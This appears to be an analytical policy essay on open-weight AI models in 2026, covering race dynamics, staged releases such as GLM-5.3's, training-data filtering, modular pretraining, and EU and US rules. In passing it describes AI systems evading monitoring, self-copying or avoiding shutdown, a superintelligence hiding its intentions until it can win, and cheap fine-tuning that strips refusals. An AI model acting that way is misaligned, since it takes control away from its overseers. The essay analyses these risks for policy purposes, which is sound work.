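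A close race makes it harder for a developer to stop. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test, and that nobody can finish until the rest of the system exists. A developer with a long lead could wait six months and stay ahead, but one with a short lead would lose it to a less careful competitor. A developer in a close race would also fall behind if it accepted a safe system that was much slower than an unsafe one.

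Whether a closed company would keep its lead after a six-month pause depends on which current estimate of the open-weight lag is right. If open-weight developers trail by four months and keep up their pace, the company will restart two months behind them. If they trail by eight months, as some private tests suggest, it will still be two months ahead.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in a close race. One developer would be less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and more people's preferences would then shape the future. How far openness spreads power depends on what developers lack. If they lack hardware, openness favours governments and companies that are already rich. If they lack one last idea, openness helps a small group, or even a "guy in a garage", to add that idea to everyone else's work and get ahead.

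Having many AI systems might also protect people if one went wrong, because others could restrain it. Bostrom doubts that this is a good argument for openness. Systems built from the same code may share the same flaw, and openness makes it easier to copy code. Alibaba's Qwen models and their many derivatives are a modern example of this copying.

Bostrom's analysis doesn't transfer directly to open weights, because he was mainly discussing source code and scientific ideas. Weights let people use a model without showing them how to train the next one. Scott Alexander, who was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan, explains in *Astral Codex Ten* that critics in 2016 expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier lab. Today, he writes, people can use an open model "but not improve upon it".

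That claim is too strong if it includes fine-tuning, but it is right about the frontier. Fully open releases come closer to what worried Bostrom, but they are also the most useful for outside scrutiny. The conflict between that risk and that benefit is mild for now because fully open models are well behind the frontier.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, four days after NVIDIA, Microsoft and others published their letter supporting open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

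They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, the OpenAI executive who had called open models decelerationist, signed too. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

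The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident led the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can evidently stop by itself for a while, but experts cited in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) say no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

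Support for the open letter varied between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, with company sizes estimated from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed few names from xAI, although Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* later described signatories from every American frontier company. Employees' signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

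The statement doesn't mention open weights, and someone could consistently support both July letters. A limit on the most advanced training runs would still let people publish and modify older models. But if the leading companies slowed down and open-weight developers did not, the open-weight developers would soon reach the frontier. The limit would then have to cover the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, which is one reason an American rule would not be enough. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. In its endorsement, OpenAI named the open-source community among the groups it hoped would help develop the tools.

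A limit would also have to take effect before a model is published, because no government could enforce an order on every copy of Kimi K3. Governments could still restrict the chips needed to train its successor, since a large training run is much easier to find than a downloaded file.

### Using a model and advancing the frontier

Hobbyists pose little threat to a limit on frontier training because they don't have the computing power to break it. Even the largest training run that pooled computers over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run. As long as that remains true, a slowdown needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies and the governments that control their chips, not of every independent developer.

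Someone could also create a serious risk without training a new model, by removing an existing model's safeguards, giving it money and passwords, and leaving it running unsupervised. If 1,000 people did this and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such failure would be 63%. The harm would depend on the model's ability and on how many computers it could reach.

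*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nobody has a plan for controlling models run by independent developers. A company may learn to control its own models very well, but its methods won't control a different model on someone else's server. The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and thinks the best closed systems will be far enough ahead to detect and stop whatever people do with older open ones. The essay argues that this would require surveillance of AI users around the world, which no government could set up quickly and few people would want.

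*Astral Codex Ten* takes a milder version of Kokotajlo's position. If closed models lead by about six months, and developers can control them, people can learn of the dangers from those models and use them to prepare before open models catch up. *Astral Codex Ten* admits that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe, so the second condition isn't met. A slowdown would also weaken the first, because closed companies would use up their lead if they paused while open-weight developers continued.

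### Closed companies and their mistakes

Open-weight developers add competitors to the AI race, but banning open weights would not end it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete closely, and *Pacing the Frontier* names competition between companies and between countries as the obstacle to slowing down. If five closed developers each had an independent 5% chance of making a bad decision, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one of them would make one.

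Reducing the field to one developer would remove the competition, but nobody outside could correct its mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the open-weights letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A monopoly with a 5% chance of error would be safer than 20 developers with a combined 64% chance, but only if it stayed as careful when nobody could challenge it.

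The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of this argument. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, so an outsider helped correct a closed developer's failure. But Hugging Face was the victim and discovered the problem only after the damage had begun. Correction at that stage would come too late if an AI system were capable enough to prevent anyone from stopping it.

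Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, proposes using openness to slow frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and asked governments to require outside evaluators inside frontier companies. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) replies that the leading companies would help write any such rules and that only they could afford to comply. Gold would instead require every company to publish the weights of any model it offers to the public.

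Gold doesn't explain why this would slow development. The most likely reason is that companies would invest less if they couldn't charge for exclusive models, as Ball fears. But Gold's law would exempt models that companies use only internally, and automated AI research takes place inside companies. A company could keep its best system private and use it to build the next one. The law would also help competitors catch up with any models the company did release, which is the effect Bostrom worried about.

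### What missing evidence can settle

In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai publishes weights, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but nobody has produced a clear case that would refute it.

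The lack of cases is weak evidence, however. Suppose the chance of a serious loss of control each year were 1% without open release and 2% with it. A year without one would be 99% likely in the first case and 98% likely in the second, so we would learn almost nothing from it about whether open release raises the risk. Smaller incidents should be more common, but people who run models privately may not notice or report them.

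Tse and colleagues also describe one way control could fail, in which an ability to evade monitoring spreads from one base model to many others. Their own list of risks omits loss of control, but they adopt safety limits from an earlier framework that cover it. Their evidence supports treating the comparison between open and closed release as unresolved, not concluding that the two are equally safe.

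Brooks warns against the opposite mistake, arguing that governments could justify almost any restriction if a speculative danger were enough. Brooks therefore wants a minimum level of confidence in the evidence before governments limit open models. That standard is reasonable for a ban, which would have immediate drawbacks, but too demanding for research into whether the danger is real, such as testing whether open models can copy themselves to other machines or avoid being shut down. Developers who wait for a serious incident before running those tests will have already published the weights when they get the results.

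### What would change the answer

Cheaper training would increase the number of developers who have to cooperate on restraint. The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, and the same fall would reduce a $500 million training run to under $1 million. The cost of training today's frontier models may not fall that quickly. But if a particular level of capability is dangerous in itself, slowing the leaders only delays when many others can reach it.

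Automated research on small hardware would make restraint even harder. Karpathy's autoresearch showed that AI agents can already improve tiny models on a single chip, but they have mostly adjusted settings and combined known methods. If a downloaded model could discover major improvements that worked at large scale, its owner would no longer be limited to what frontier companies had already produced. Bostrom's person in a garage would become a realistic competitor, and an agreement among a dozen companies would not be enough to restrain development.

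A slowdown is easier to achieve if developers who are behind depend on the leaders. *America First* notes that people often claim both that China would overtake the United States during a pause and that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. Anthropic's new defences against distillation should help test the second claim. If Chinese companies' open-weight models keep improving despite these defences, a slowdown will have to include those companies.

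## Rules and release practices that try to keep the benefits and limit the harm

Developers and governments have options besides publishing every model or banning open weights, and these differ a lot in whom they burden. A developer can delay publication, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or give the weights only to approved users. A government can set requirements for the largest models or ban models developed in a particular country.

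| Option | Misuse | Outside research | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the weights while selected partners test the model | Gives defenders a short head start | Full access, but later | A short wait |
| Giving the weights only to approved users | Harder until somebody leaks them | Only for people the developer approves | No access |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Makes some knowledge slow to restore | Little effect outside the filtered subject | Little effect |
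| Legal duties above a compute threshold | Covers the largest models but can miss efficient ones | Little effect | Exempt in nearly every case |
| Barring models from one country | Little effect on criminals, who can ignore the rule | Loses widely studied models | Lose many of the models they build on |

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's security and strengthened its safeguards. On its *GLM-5.3* page, the company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but in Z.ai's tests the extra post-training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

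According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first opened the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to users of its online service, and finally released the weights to the public. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the organisations that had helped Z.ai look for software flaws with the model, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It is unclear whether these organisations also carried out the final safety tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

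Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under its own licence. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), people may run the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially, and only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering it to others as a service.

The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that only on its own service. Axios reports that the company admitted it couldn't control what people did with the weights. Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in most attempts. Two weeks was also a short head start for defenders. Firefox could get two weekly updates in that time, but a hospital that takes three months to install an update would have been no safer.

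Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, while the main model was still on hold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models for longer, by requiring organisations to register before using them.

Researchers and hobbyists lost almost nothing by waiting. The model's page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. Hardware was a bigger obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running the model at home. Even at that size, about 2.3 bits per parameter, the model is far too large for a gaming card.

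### Deciding when not to publish

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. It takes a developer through six stages:

1. **Identification:** list the ways people could misuse the model or cause accidents with it.
2. **Thresholds:** define unacceptable outcomes, or "red lines", and early warning signs, or "yellow lines".
3. **Analysis:** test the model before release, including versions that the testers have modified as an attacker would.
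4. **Evaluation:** put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Mitigation:** reduce the risk, mostly before publication, because few measures work afterwards.
6. **Governance:** settle who is responsible within the company and among those who host or modify the model.

A developer can publish a model rated green in full. A yellow rating calls for a staged release, access for approved researchers only, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

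Tse and colleagues base the threshold on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a modified version could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society could withstand. A developer might therefore be right to withhold a model today and publish it next year, after more organisations have repaired their software. The threshold is also lower for open weights than for a closed service, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone.

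This list of considerations is sensible, but the framework contains no numerical cut-offs. The red lines are in a separate document, and the developer weighs everything in what Tse and colleagues call a "holistic judgment". Two companies could apply the framework honestly to the same model and disagree, and the less cautious one would then publish it.

The yellow zone is the hardest to manage. Closed developers manage this level of risk by vetting customers and filtering requests, but nobody can do that for a downloaded file. Restricting downloads to approved researchers may not last, since Meta tried it with the first LLaMA and the weights leaked within about a week.

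The framework recommends outside audits and intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, but only simple checks for models well below them, so small developers avoid most of the work. However, a standard tied to the frontier becomes looser as the frontier advances. In a few years GLM-5.3 will be far behind the best closed models, but it will still be able to attack computers that have not been updated since 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

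### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards that a developer adds after training are easy to remove. Unlearning, for example, is meant to make a trained model forget a dangerous subject, but according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. A model that never learned the subject should be harder to misuse.

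EleutherAI tested this idea with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The team trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which it had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. First, a program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

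The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one version of a test of weapons-related biology. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly broke another safeguard. This matters because hobbyists can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

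Filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt or when they had a search tool, and fine-tuning combined with search defeated every defence the team tried. The 300 million tokens used in the attack were only 0.05% of the original training data, so an attacker with more text and money might do better. The test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real danger, and the models were far weaker than GLM-5.3.

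Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, and suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal. Filtering seems to work better for removing a whole technical field than for removing general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues also list 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer, several of which concern filtering. Nobody knows whether a large model could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, or how to filter reliably across many languages. A developer may also train a model for months before discovering that the filter failed, and then have to start again.

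Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on the experiment, told Fortune (2025) that such research is too expensive for most academic and non-profit groups, and that the large companies reveal very little about their own filtering. Published weights are not enough for this work, because researchers also need to know what the developer removed.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

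Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to offer advanced virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models, which Anthropic considers too expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from one training run. The team, mostly from the research company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic. Their method adds small blocks to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject:

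1. When the training text is ordinary, the program updates the main network. It sometimes switches on one of the extra blocks too, so that the main network learns to work with or without them.
2. When the text is about virology, the program also switches on the virology block. It always updates that block but updates the main network only part of the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the block.
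3. After training, the developer can remove the block from one version and keep it in another.

For an open-weight release, the developer would publish the version without the block that holds the knowledge, so nobody could restore that knowledge by switching the block back on.

The researchers first tried this on children's stories, with a few topics standing in for dangerous subjects. They scored each model by the share of a standard model's training needed to predict each kind of story equally well. The modular model scored 95% on topics the developer kept, compared with 96% for separate filtered models. On one removed topic, its score fell to 61%. It didn't fall to zero because a model can learn a lot about one kind of story from others.

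An 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language gave similar results. The separation improved as the team scaled the models up to 5 billion parameters. One training run could also produce the same set of versions that would have taken five runs with filtering.

The evidence about tampering is weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject, 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. GLM-5.3 is also about 150 times larger than the largest model Roland and colleagues tested. The forum version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls the work preliminary and states that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

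Both methods suit biology better than hacking. Most people never need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, but programmers who repair software need much the same knowledge as those who attack it. If Z.ai had removed that knowledge from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had a much less useful model for investigating the July 2026 break-in. GLM-5.3 also gained its hacking skill through post-training practice on a base model that was already public, so filtering the pretraining data might not have prevented it.

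### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but not if they publish the weights and information about the model under a free and open-source licence. They must still follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

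The licence has to be open in practice. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out terms that restrict commercial use or require large users to get a separate licence. Kimi K3's terms would probably disqualify it, and GLM-5.3's might too.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, protect them against hackers and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission's code of practice acknowledges that nobody can properly monitor a model once its weights are published. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code relies more on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will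 build on the model.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can become a provider with duties of their own only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. For Apertus 70B, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost over $5 million at the price Ai2 paid for Olmo 3. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hobbyist with one chip would have to run it at full speed for more than a year to reach this lower threshold.

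Hobbyists who make adapters or quantised copies are therefore exempt from these duties. People who remove safeguards are also exempt, as Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, because removing them takes almost no computation. In one experiment, researchers used ten harmful examples to undo the refusals of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since it would burden thousands of harmless hobbyists with paperwork that criminals would ignore. Other laws, such as those against fraud and hacking, still apply to what people do with a modified model.

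### Why compute thresholds lose their force

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and because it clearly separates companies from hobbyists. At Olmo 3's cost per operation, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $25 million. Even the internet-based Covenant-72B run used only about a twentieth as many operations.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its parameters at a time, so by the usual estimate its pretraining would reach the European threshold only after

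10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

That is nearly three times as much text as the Swiss team used for Apertus. Post-training also counts toward the threshold, so GLM-5.3 may be above it, but a model with the same hacking ability could plausibly fall below it.

Better training methods make this problem worse every year. If they improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, as Gundlach estimates, then after five years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with just under 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Olmo 3 took. Open projects such as the NanoGPT speedrun contribute to this progress. Distillation also lets a small model acquire, with little computation, abilities that somebody else paid to develop.

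A government could keep lowering the compute threshold, but the rules would eventually cover universities and non-profits. Testing what models can do is more accurate, though it costs more and can happen only once a model exists. A government could combine the two by using a high compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, then using the results to decide what happens next. This is close to Amodei's July 2026 call for compulsory tests. In its statement, Anthropic also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and academics.

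Revenue thresholds, like the one in GLM-5.3's licence, are even easier to apply. They exempt hobbyists completely, but they measure a company's ability to pay for a review rather than the danger of its model.

### American proposals

The United States has considered restricting models by country. The Trump administration revived a push to ban Chinese models in July 2026, but it had not produced a general ban by early December. Zhou's article on the subject, written that autumn, is titled *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

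The US government could ban Chinese models by stopping its own agencies from using them, forbidding American companies to host them, or ordering Hugging Face to remove the files. Removing them from Hugging Face would affect users worldwide, but Chinese platforms such as ModelScope could still offer them. American export controls are little help because they generally don't cover technology that is already public. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

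A broad ban on Chinese models would damage outside research more than any other option. Much of the work on emergent misalignment and individual neurons used Alibaba's Qwen models, and American researchers could no longer easily repeat it. Hobbyists would lose the base for their many Qwen derivatives. They could turn to Olmo, NVIDIA's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Spark Open, but the strongest open models would be out of reach. The government might have a good reason to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, where a hidden fault could help a foreign state, but it could do that without stopping students from downloading them.

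Congress is considering broader rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
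- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others unintentionally.

The MONITOR Act's approval process would affect open-weight models most, because blocking a model does little once its weights are published. If a closed model failed a later test, its developer could switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but an open-weight developer couldn't switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

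Liability would also be a greater burden for open developers. Anthropic can watch for signs that Claude is causing damage and step in, whereas Meta can't see what people do with Muse Spark Open. If a court held Meta responsible for a version that a stranger had modified, it would have a strong reason to stop publishing its models, but if developers had no responsibility for modified versions, they would have less reason to make their safeguards last. Lawmakers will have to decide where a developer's responsibility ends, which Tse and colleagues regard as an open question.

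None of these bills could easily force Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, to get US government approval before releasing model weights. A strict American law might therefore restrain American open-weight developers but not their Chinese competitors, unless it also covered the companies that host models.

### When restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open models can reduce authorities' knowledge of AI use more than it reduces the danger. People who lose a legal way to use a model may turn to foreign services, smuggled chips or private copies. The problem is worst in poorer countries, which often lack the hardware to train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs.

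The evidence is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how many do or whether the restrictions failed overall. A rule that stops most people can be worthwhile even if the rest become harder to detect.

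The argument is more convincing for hosted models than for downloaded ones, because authorities already can't see what people do with models they run at home. An American company that hosts GLM-5.3 can log requests and close accounts, and a ban would send its customers to hosts abroad or to their own machines. Authorities would lose some visibility, but perhaps not much, since no host stopped Epoch AI's researchers from using GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox.

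Gomes would put the controls in future chips, which could prove what kind of work they were doing and block large unauthorised jobs. This might make an agreement on frontier training easier to enforce, but it could also put a monitoring device inside hobbyists' own computers, removing much of the privacy that makes local models attractive. Existing chips would also lack these features for years. Gomes accepts that both problems need solving.

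### Whether to wait for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander argued in *Astral Codex Ten* in August 2026 that people who worry about open weights should state their predictions but not campaign for a ban yet. He thinks open weights could help ordinary people stay independent of a few companies, so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show they can manage the risks.

The argument assumes that governments rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster that has not happened, but react strongly after a first one, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Safety advocates should therefore save their political influence for dangers where the first disaster would be too late. Alexander puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that group, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. Alexander leaves out criminal hacking because, although it might cause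 billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biology is the difficult case. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the public would then demand a ban.

Alexander acknowledges that the argument is weaker because biological attacks are very rare. Suppose somebody attempts one every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the harm to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the world would probably get no warning. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people first anyway.

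Özcan and colleagues take the opposite view on timing, arguing that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because people may discover only after a model's release that it is dangerous. A ban at that point would stop the next model, but not the one that had caused the harm or any others already released.

Those models could also become more dangerous after the ban, just as GLM-5.2 became much better at hacking after Z.ai gave it further post-training. A lone criminal could not easily do this without a well-funded company's resources, but a hostile government could, even if nobody published another model.

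The first harm may also be hard to recognise. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack did not lead to a general ban on open weights. If the public expects a single dramatic event, a gradual rise in ordinary break-ins may never provoke the reaction Alexander predicts.

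For hacking, Alexander's case for waiting is still fairly strong. The damage so far seems limited, and defenders benefit from open models, so a ban would hurt them immediately. Delays like Z.ai's are useful in the meantime, though they should preferably last months instead of two weeks. The case for acting first is stronger for biology, because one attack could be far worse than any earlier incident that warned of it. Governments could require filtering and tests before publication without banning open weights, and neither would burden hobbyists much. Alexander would probably not object, since he has accepted policies that make open release harder if they are worthwhile for other reasons.
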